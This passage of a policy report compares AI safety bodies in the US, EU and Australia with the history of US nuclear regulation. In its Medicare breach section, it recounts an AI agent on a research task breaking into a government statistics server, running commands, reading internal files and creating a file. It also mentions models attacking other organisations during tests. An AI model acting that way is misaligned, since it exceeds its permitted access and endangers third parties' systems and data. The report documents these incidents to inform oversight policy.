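A few days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America dominant. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead*. None of them is from the Commerce Department. The force will also oversee the government's dealings with AI developers, a role that overlaps with the centre's job as the industry's main point of contact.

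### Two bills

Congress is considering two very different proposals. The House Science, Space and Technology Committee unanimously approved the first, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 25 June 2026. The bill, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would put the centre into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

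Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Their bill would make government testing compulsory and give the job to the NSA.

Obernolte's bill would leave the centre's present work much as it is. A company ready to release a powerful model could choose whether to offer it to the centre. If it did, the centre would test the model and report what it found, and the company would decide what to do about the results.

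The American AI Security Act would first require the Commerce Department to write regulations for the models it covers, in coordination with the NSA and the Defense Department. A company with a covered model would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but it could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. A substantial modification would require another review, according to MeriTalk's account of the bill.

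That bill would in effect make the NSA a regulator, while Obernolte's would keep the centre as an evaluator. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing it. The value of the review would therefore depend on how many specialists the NSA could hire.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has the clearances, but it also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, and a model that is good at hacking would be useful to it. The public would probably learn less from the NSA's reviews than from the centre's old reports. Congress could avoid some of these problems by making access compulsory and having the centre do the tests, but neither bill would do so.

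Obernolte's bill orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another Commerce Department office or into its own agency within the department, and whether it needs more powers. According to Transformer's two unnamed sources, some lawmakers have considered other departments, such as Energy or State. They worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. Moving the centre to a department without that job would bring it closer to structural separation.

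Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for a president to abolish it or change its tasks. That would not by itself stop a president from dismissing another director after four days, or from telling the next one not to publish. To prevent this, Congress would have to explicitly protect the director's post and require publication.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a broader bill on frontier AI that she wrote with Obernolte. Her new version would add audits of companies that use AI to build better AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By their count, Democrats will hold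 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so without substantial Republican support the centre will be established in law only if Trump agrees to it.

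## The European Union and Australia: safety work beside AI promotion

The European Union (EU) and Australia both keep AI safety work close to AI promotion. The EU gave both jobs to a single office, which also enforces a law. Australia gave them to two bodies in the same department, neither of which has power over AI companies. The EU office began using its powers in August 2026. In November, the Australian government announced that it would create a regulator, after an AI agent broke into one of the government's websites.

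### How the EU AI Office came to have two jobs

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in January 2024, while the EU was still finishing the AI Act, the law the office now enforces. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the office in the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's department for digital policy. The office has to follow that department's annual management plan.

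The Commission's decision gave the office a dual mandate from the start. The office develops tests for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind chatbots. It also watches for unforeseen risks and investigates possible breaches of the Act. A separate list of tasks includes working with start-ups and supporting "the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" to promote Europe's competitiveness and growth.

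The same budget also funds both halves of the mandate. The office's operating costs come from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, which the Commission counts among its measures for promoting AI and dealing with its risks. The decision required the department to draw the office's permanent officials from its existing staff, so each one assigned to enforcement left one fewer for the department's other work.

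The European Commission lists six units in its AI Office. Judging by their names, two (AI Safety, and Regulation and Compliance) do most of the regulatory work. The other four cover research excellence and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for the good of society, and AI in health and life sciences. The office also has a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs.

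The office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy, gave the figures in reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked after the news about Anthropic's Mythos model whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Even so, the British institute has more than twice as many technical staff as the unit has staff in total.

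Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance units need at least 200 people between them, which is more than Virkkunen's figure for all six units. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also reported that the office had a budget of €46.5 million, less than half what the British institute started with, and that at least two of the office's staff had left for the British institute in 2025.

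### Powers over general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Every developer must document its model, tell firms that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers whose models could cause harm on a wide scale, which the Act calls systemic risk, must also test those models for weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these further duties, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, although models that were on the market before August 2025 have a transition period.

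Enforcement can start with a legally binding request for information, which includes a deadline and a warning that the company could be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

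Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct faults than large fines in the first year. He told Help Net Security, for *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), that an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

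Engineers, contractors and others who work with a developer can also report it to the office anonymously through a secure inbox, and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain about that developer through a separate channel.

Before August 2026 the office had to ask for access much as the British institute does, but it had less success. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about Mythos but had not agreed to provide it, and a Commission spokesman avoided saying whether anyone had formally asked. The British institute was already testing Mythos, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out. At that stage, the British institute gained more access through good relations with developers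 and a reputation for technical skill than the Commission did through the prospect of legal powers.

The office sent its first requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set, sent to developers, covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. According to Mondaq, those companies were questioned about transparency and copyright, and the number that received safety questions is not public. Some news reports have confused the two sets and described all 30 companies as facing questions about safety.

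The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both had admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. A Commission spokesman said in September that it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. On 11 October, six weeks after sending the requests, the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

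A request for information is a modest first step, but a company is obliged to answer it, while answering the British institute's questions is voluntary. The office's power to evaluate models will be less useful until it can do the evaluations itself. In September the Commission was still building secure facilities for testing the most advanced models, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

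### Whether one office can promote and enforce

The Commission holds that the two jobs belong together. Its founding decision describes a "twin objective" of promoting AI and addressing its risks, and the AI Act aims both to increase the use of AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The British ministers' argument that safety work encourages adoption applies here too. There is also a practical advantage in having engineers who understand the models work near the people who write policy for start-ups.

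This works as long as safe AI is also what sells. Suppose the safety unit wants to restrict a European model while the innovation unit is helping start-ups that depend on it. Both units belong to the same department, so its head would have to choose, and outsiders might never learn of the disagreement. The office also cannot settle the matter alone, because in an investigation it helps prepare decisions that the Commission then makes. Virkkunen, who speaks for the Commission on enforcement, is also responsible for making Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

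The EU does not always describe safety work and AI promotion as equal parts of the AI Office's job. *The European AI Office*, a page on the official EU website data.europa.eu, describes the office's "clear mission" as supporting those building Europe's AI future. This may only reflect the enthusiastic tone of a website about open data, and it does not change the legal duties. But a developer who read the page would be surprised to receive a request for information from the office.

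Virkkunen has been critical of the American companies. In October she said their warnings about human extinction might be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not sell it. She also thought competition might lead some companies to release products without enough testing. She believes the Commission has all the tools it needs, including advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts.

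However, being strict with these companies does little to hinder the Commission's promotion of European AI. Europe has no frontier developer of its own, according to The Decoder, so delaying an American model would not hurt European AI and might even help it. Fining OpenAI would therefore be weak evidence that the office can resist its own promotional mandate, and American officials would probably call it protectionism. Fining Mistral, the French developer, would be much better evidence, but the office has not had to decide publicly whether to do that.

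### Australia's institute and the National AI Centre

Australia set up its institute after retreating from regulation. Ed Husic, the industry and science minister until May 2025, had spent two and a half years consulting on mandatory rules for high-risk AI. The government dropped the plan after Tim Ayres replaced him. It also spent A$200,000 over 15 months convening an expert advisory body, which it scrapped in February 2026, according to IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*. The government replaced both with a National AI Plan, which relied on existing laws, and an AI Safety Institute.

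Ayres announced the institute in November 2025. In the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, he said it would assess the risks of AI and make Australians "confident to use this game-changing technology safely". His department, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, designed and housed it. In *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), an internal submission released under freedom of information, the department recommended only that ministers note its approach.

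The institute tests new models, studies how developers build and train them, and tracks the harm that AI does to people in everyday use. It also helps existing regulators make sure that AI companies comply with the law, including legal standards of fairness, a subject close to the work on bias that the British institute has given up. But it can only advise those regulators, which keep all their responsibilities, according to *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' safety chapter in the National AI Plan.

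The National AI Centre does most of the promotion. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, used to run it. According to iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024), the government moved it into the industry department in 2024 with a package of A$21.6 million over four years, which also paid for an advisory board. The centre publishes guidance on adopting AI and runs a National AI Week. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* says the centre turns the institute's findings into practical advice for businesses.

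The two bodies did this in August 2026. The institute's first publication was a report it had commissioned from Gradient Institute, a research organisation, on what can go wrong when one company's AI agents deal with another's. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes it as a framework for managing those risks. In *When AI agents interact*, Solomon (2026) presented the findings to businesses for the National AI Centre. The companies that most need to read such a report are those about to let agents place orders with their suppliers, and a safety institute might have struggled to reach them on its own.

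Australia has gone further than the EU in separating the two tasks, since different teams do them and the institute has no instruction to increase sales of AI. But it falls short of full structural separation because both teams answer to the same department and minister. AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that Ayres, asked about this, said he had "no apprehensions" about his department's capacity to give him frank and fearless advice. He pointed out that Britain and Canada had also put their institutes inside departments. His answer covers what officials will tell him in private, but not whether they could publish a finding that made businesses less keen on AI.

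### A small budget

Australia's institute gets A$29.8 million over four years from the 2025–26 financial year, and A$7.9 million a year after that, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. The four-year funding averages about A$7.5 million a year. Singapore's institute has about A$11 million a year and Canada's has A$50 million over five years, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

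*Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, argues that Australia lacks early access to Mythos because its institute's budget is too small. It says Britain's institute gets 16 times as much money and sees new models early as a result. Money can't be the whole explanation, because the American centre tests unreleased models on a fraction of the British budget. Developers also have reasons to cooperate with Washington that don't apply to Canberra.

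Even a generous budget would have come too late for the institute to do much in 2026. In June the government chose the philosopher Kate Conroy to lead it, and she kept her job leading responsible AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute* (2026). By then the institute had signed memorandums of understanding with some frontier developers and taken over Australia's part in the international network's joint tests. Australia also has a technology partnership with Britain, which the National AI Plan describes as a foundation for working together on AI.

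### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server through the public page for requesting reports. This let it read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

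Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message the next day, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the weakness four days later. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email and three months after the breach, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents that the government gave Parliament in November.

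Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay, and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). His department led the taskforce that investigated the breach. The institute and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, also took part, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*. OpenAI later admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)).

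It would be unfair to count this as a failure of testing, because the agent was inside OpenAI and even a larger institute in Canberra would have had no right to examine it. The delay occurred because Australian law gave the institute no power to demand a report, OpenAI emailed the wrong inbox, and the agency that opened the email took days to pass on the news. In Europe, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. It is less certain that this duty would have covered an agent OpenAI was using only internally, though Virkkunen says the rules apply throughout a model's life.

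### A separate regulator for Australia

The government had begun to change its mind about regulation before it knew of the breach. In July 2026 Albanese announced national standards for AI, with legislation due in early 2027, and put a new Office of AI in his department to draft them. The plans then mainly concerned data centres and payment for Australian writers and artists, and he was still "serious about attracting frontier AI investment", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*.

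On 10 November the government added frontier AI to those plans. Companies that want to operate in Australia would have to control and secure their models during development and after release, let independent evaluators test them, and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet said which models the law would cover or when it would take effect.

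The institute would stay in the industry department and carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian government has adopted an arrangement close to the one the House of Commons committee proposed for Britain. Until the Australian Parliament passes the law, the institute keeps the remit it had before the breach.

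On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach. One was to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). The government published the recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Richard Marles, the defence minister, told reporters that the report showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". He may be right, but readers can't check his claim without the full report.

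A parliamentary committee on AI then went further, asking in its final report for evaluators who work inside the developers with access like an employee's. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarised the report on 2 December. For models trained abroad, the committee suggests relying on the international network of institutes. It also wants to stop regulators from using a company's compulsory incident report to punish it, although they could still investigate independently. This would give companies less reason to hide incidents or describe them vaguely.

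The committee also recommended more money for the institute. If the law passes and the budget stays the same, the institute will have to assess the models of some of the world's richest companies on less than A$8 million a year. It could rely on British and American tests, but the White House has already shown that it can interrupt them. In that case, the Australian regulator would also be enforcing a law using evidence it could not obtain itself.

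## Nuclear power in the United States

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the jobs of helping a commercial nuclear industry grow and protecting the public from it. The European Commission gave its AI Office the same two jobs for AI seventy years later. Congress split the AEC in 1974, creating a separate regulator. Less than five years later, about half the core melted in a reactor that the new regulator had licensed at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania.

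### One agency with two jobs

Congress had created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 mainly to run the nuclear weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It required the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and to write rules protecting public health and safety. Officials were in a hurry because of the Cold War. They feared that countries short of power would turn to the Soviet Union if it developed civilian reactors first. The United States had no pressing need for the electricity.

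Walker and Wellock (2010) write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the AEC put its weapons and promotional work ahead of regulation. They wrote it for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator and has some interest in its predecessor being poorly regarded. But they also credit the AEC's regulatory staff with working conscientiously and imposing requirements that the industry opposed.

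AEC officials knew that an accident could ruin the industry, but they also worried that strict rules would keep companies out of it. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The next year a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, had reservations about the design, but the AEC granted a construction permit.

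### The emergency cooling hearings

The fuel in a reactor stays hot after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive decay continues to release heat. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core again within a minute or so. Engineers were confident that the containment building of a small reactor would hold even if the emergency system failed and the core melted. By 1967 an AEC task force had concluded that containment could fail in the much larger reactors that utilities were ordering. Public safety then depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which the AEC had hardly tested.

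Milton Shaw ran both the AEC's development of new reactors and its research into the safety of existing ones. He favoured the breeder programme. The journalist Robert Gillette reported in *Science* that between 1965 and 1968 the AEC diverted or failed to spend $12 million, or 8.5%, of the money Congress had provided for safety research.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at an AEC site in Idaho finally tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. They heated the core electrically, let the water escape through a break, and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. The model differed too much from a real reactor to prove that a real system would fail, but the result contradicted the computer programs the AEC used to judge reactor safety.

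The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information about them even from its congressional oversight committee. Utilities wanted faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Richard Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling. Walker and Wellock write that the rules would force some plants to run at lower power. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account written soon afterwards and sympathetic to the AEC's critics, describes the rules as convenient for the industry, because every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet them.

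The critics were a small group called the Union of Concerned Scientists. Its objections helped bring about public hearings, which opened in January 1972, took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC refused to let its opponents subpoena documents or witnesses. It released many of its internal memos only after they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

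The memos showed that the AEC's own specialists had doubts. Morris Rosen led the branch that assessed how reactor systems would perform, and Robert Colmar was his deputy. They had told the task force writing the rules that nobody could predict the cooling system's performance well enough to license reactors on that basis. Colmar testified that the rules were "a triumph of hope over reason". The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post as the hearings began, and Colmar asked for a transfer.

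Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had shown fuel rods swelling and bursting at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the limit in the rules. The AEC cancelled funding for this work in June 1971. P. L. Rittenhouse, who had done the experiments, told the hearings that many colleagues shared his concerns, and he read out 28 names when the opponents' lawyer asked him to back this up.

Curtis Haire, who managed nuclear safety work for the contractor in Idaho, testified that his laboratory had been forced to cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. When Shaw was asked whether he censored the Idaho reports, he said yes, "if you want to use that terminology", and explained that he wanted facts without speculation. Haire later lost his job and got another in "program development". The people responsible denied that this was a reprisal, but the president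 of his company had warned that employees who damaged relations with the AEC might not keep their positions.

James Schlesinger, who became chairman of the AEC in 1971, behaved differently from Shaw. He asked Oak Ridge's director to make sure that the lab's scientists testified without reservation, and he told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles. The final cooling rule made small but important changes to the interim one. Even so, the researchers had found a hazard early, and the manager who decided whether to fund more tests and what to publish was also in charge of building the next generation of reactors.

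### The split of 1974

A law breaking up the AEC could appeal both to people who wanted stricter regulation and to people who wanted faster licensing. Critics compared the agency to a fox guarding the henhouse. Industry was unhappy with the pace of licensing, and after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster.

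President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The NRC took over regulation on 19 January 1975, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the rest of the AEC's work (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Administration became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. This was a full structural separation of regulation from development. The NRC had five commissioners and final authority over safety questions, so nobody responsible for developing reactors could overrule it. But it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and unsolved problems.

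The principle later entered international law. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires each country to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its nuclear regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The treaty doesn't define "effective", and the parties check compliance only by reviewing one another's reports. Japan was a party, but it kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

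### What Three Mile Island revealed about the new regulator

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve in the second reactor at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. The instrument readings were confusing, and the operators, who didn't realise that they were losing water, cut the flow from the emergency system to a trickle. The containment building held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 escaped. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. About 144,000 people nevertheless left the area in the days that followed.

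President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission, made 12 findings about the NRC. The first concerned the split that had created the agency. One of the NRC's own commissioners thought it was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry", and the inquiry found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put safety first.

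According to the inquiry, the NRC could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for further study of possible accidents before the Three Mile Island reactor entered commercial operation. NRC staff labelled the request generic and licensed the reactor two years later without an answer.

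Inspectors concentrated on equipment that the NRC classed as "safety-related". That category excluded the valve that stuck open, because a second valve could close off the same pipe, and it excluded the second valve because the first was in front of it.

The NRC had also received a warning. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted emergency cooling during a similar incident. An NRC publication listed the incident as a valve malfunction and didn't mention what the operators had done. One inspector spent about five months of 1978 trying to interest his superiors in the operators' mistake, then went directly to two of the commissioners, who met him a week before the accident at Three Mile Island and took him seriously.

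Some of the findings suggest deference to industry. As early as 1975, the NRC had considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents, but a trade association's opposition delayed them, and the lack of these instruments added to the confusion in the control room. The NRC also sometimes reduced fines to spare the companies financial hardship. But most of the findings describe an agency that was simply badly run. Its offices didn't share information, and nobody looked for patterns in the reports from operating plants. Shortly before the accident, the main inspector for the damaged reactor had completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment.

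Changing who the regulator answered to could not fix those faults. The inquiry concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not provide an acceptable level of safety. The case shows that a regulator can have a clear safety mandate and legal powers and still fail to pass a warning from one office to another. The split may still have been worthwhile, since the NRC was four years old and nobody knows whether an undivided AEC would have done worse.

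The NRC responded by placing at least two resident inspectors at every plant site, tightening operator training and testing, and opening an office to study operating data. Complaints about unsolved generic problems continued. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) described decades of delay in fixing known flaws, and reported that many observers believed the industry had captured the NRC. The group campaigns against government misconduct, so it isn't neutral, but its complaint closely matches one of Kemeny's findings from 17 years earlier.

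### The industry's own inspectors

The Kemeny Commission also wanted the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in Atlanta, and every company that operated a reactor joined. Cooperating was in their own interest, because an accident at one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them, and federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute if the damages exceed the responsible plant's insurance. Veterans of the navy's reactor programme ran INPO in its early years and brought the navy programme's exacting habits with them.

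INPO visits each plant roughly every two years. A team of about 20, including staff borrowed from other utilities, spends around two weeks watching people operate and maintain the plant. The team compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, whereas an NRC inspector checks compliance with the rules. The team reports its findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

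INPO keeps the grades confidential but has shown them to the assembled chief executives at an annual meeting, so the head of a company with a poor grade knows that the others have seen it. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Secrecy encourages plant staff to speak frankly to the reviewers, but people living near a plant can't find out its grade.

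Peer pressure has sometimes needed the backing of a regulator. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company, and its two most senior executives left within months. INPO had found the problem before the NRC did, but it couldn't close the plant, and its criticism had much more effect after the NRC's shutdown order.

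Both bodies missed a serious fault at Davis-Besse, the plant where operators had made the mistake in 1977. In March 2002 workers discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by about six weeks, and its inspector general later found that it did so in large part to spare the company money. By 2002 the NRC had been separate from any agency that promoted nuclear power for 27 years.

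American reactors have run much more reliably since INPO began its visits. According to federal energy statistics, they produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and they have usually exceeded 90% since. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Output doesn't measure safety, but a plant that rarely breaks down needs its emergency systems less often.

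INPO deserves only part of the credit, because over the same years the NRC tightened its own rules, operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the worst plants. In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which made an idle reactor more expensive for its owner, and a few specialist companies bought plants from small utilities. Every operator joined INPO at once, so there are no American plants outside it for comparison.

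The accident record is also weaker evidence than it looks. No large American reactor has melted down since 1979, but only about a tenth of the industry's operating experience came before that date. If the risk had stayed constant, a single meltdown would have had about a 10% chance of falling in that first tenth, which is too high to rule out luck.

### Licensing times and construction costs

Utilities were complaining about slow regulation well before the split. In 1965 the AEC took about a year on average to process an application for a construction permit. By 1970 it took over 18 months, and that year one executive called licensing "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". The main cause was a shortage of staff. Over those five years the number of regulators grew by about 50% while their caseload grew by about 600%. The new designs were also larger and harder to assess.

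In an executive order of May 2025, President Donald Trump blamed the NRC for the slowdown in new reactors. According to the order, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order also objects to the NRC's practice of charging applicants by the hour, which gives it little financial reason to hurry. At the signing, Joe Dominguez, who runs Constellation, the country's largest nuclear operator, said companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

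Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, a critical essay on the accident reports, argues that reorganising the NRC didn't bring its incentives into line with society's need for cheap, clean electricity at a tolerable risk. This is a serious objection to a pure safety mandate. The public will blame a regulator for an accident at a plant it approved, but hardly anyone will blame it if a plant is never built. Utilities that didn't build reactors often burned coal, and air pollution from coal kills people every year, so refusing a reactor isn't always safer. The NRC certainly raised costs after Three Mile Island, because companies had to alter half-built plants while paying high interest on their loans.

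The timing of the industry's decline doesn't fit the case against the NRC well. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the oil embargo, and American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the 1970s. The cost problems had started in the 1960s, when General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Manufacturers were designing reactors as large as 1,000 megawatts or more when nobody had much experience of running one above 200. Walker and Wellock note that utilities made the same jump in size with coal-fired plants and were also disappointed with the results, although coal plants didn't have to satisfy a nuclear regulator.

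The best recent evidence of how regulation affects new reactors comes from two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the only ones that American utilities have both ordered and completed since the 1970s. Their owners applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) caused some of the trouble by rejecting part of the design of the building that shields the reactor in 2009. But construction took far longer than licensing, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during construction. The NRC licensed 12 other large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but companies either abandoned them or never started building them.

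Cheap natural gas also helped to close about a dozen reactors that already had licences. One was the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which Constellation now plans to restart.

### The changes of 2024 to 2026

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed in July 2024, to reduce licensing fees for advanced reactors and offer prizes for new technology. The act also required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In its new statement, adopted in January 2025, the NRC says it protects the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

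Trump's Executive Order 14300 went much further. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a licence for a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one could continue operating. It also required the NRC to rewrite all its regulations within 18 months and reconsider its radiation limits. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the order pressed the NRC to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. The order set a national goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024.

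That goal belongs to the government as a whole. When reporters asked the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, whether the country was on track to meet it, he declined to forecast and said only that the licensing rules would be ready when companies were. This is a proper answer for a regulator, but the NRC is now closer to having a dual mandate than at any time since 1974, because the president has told it to consider the industry's benefits as well as its risks.

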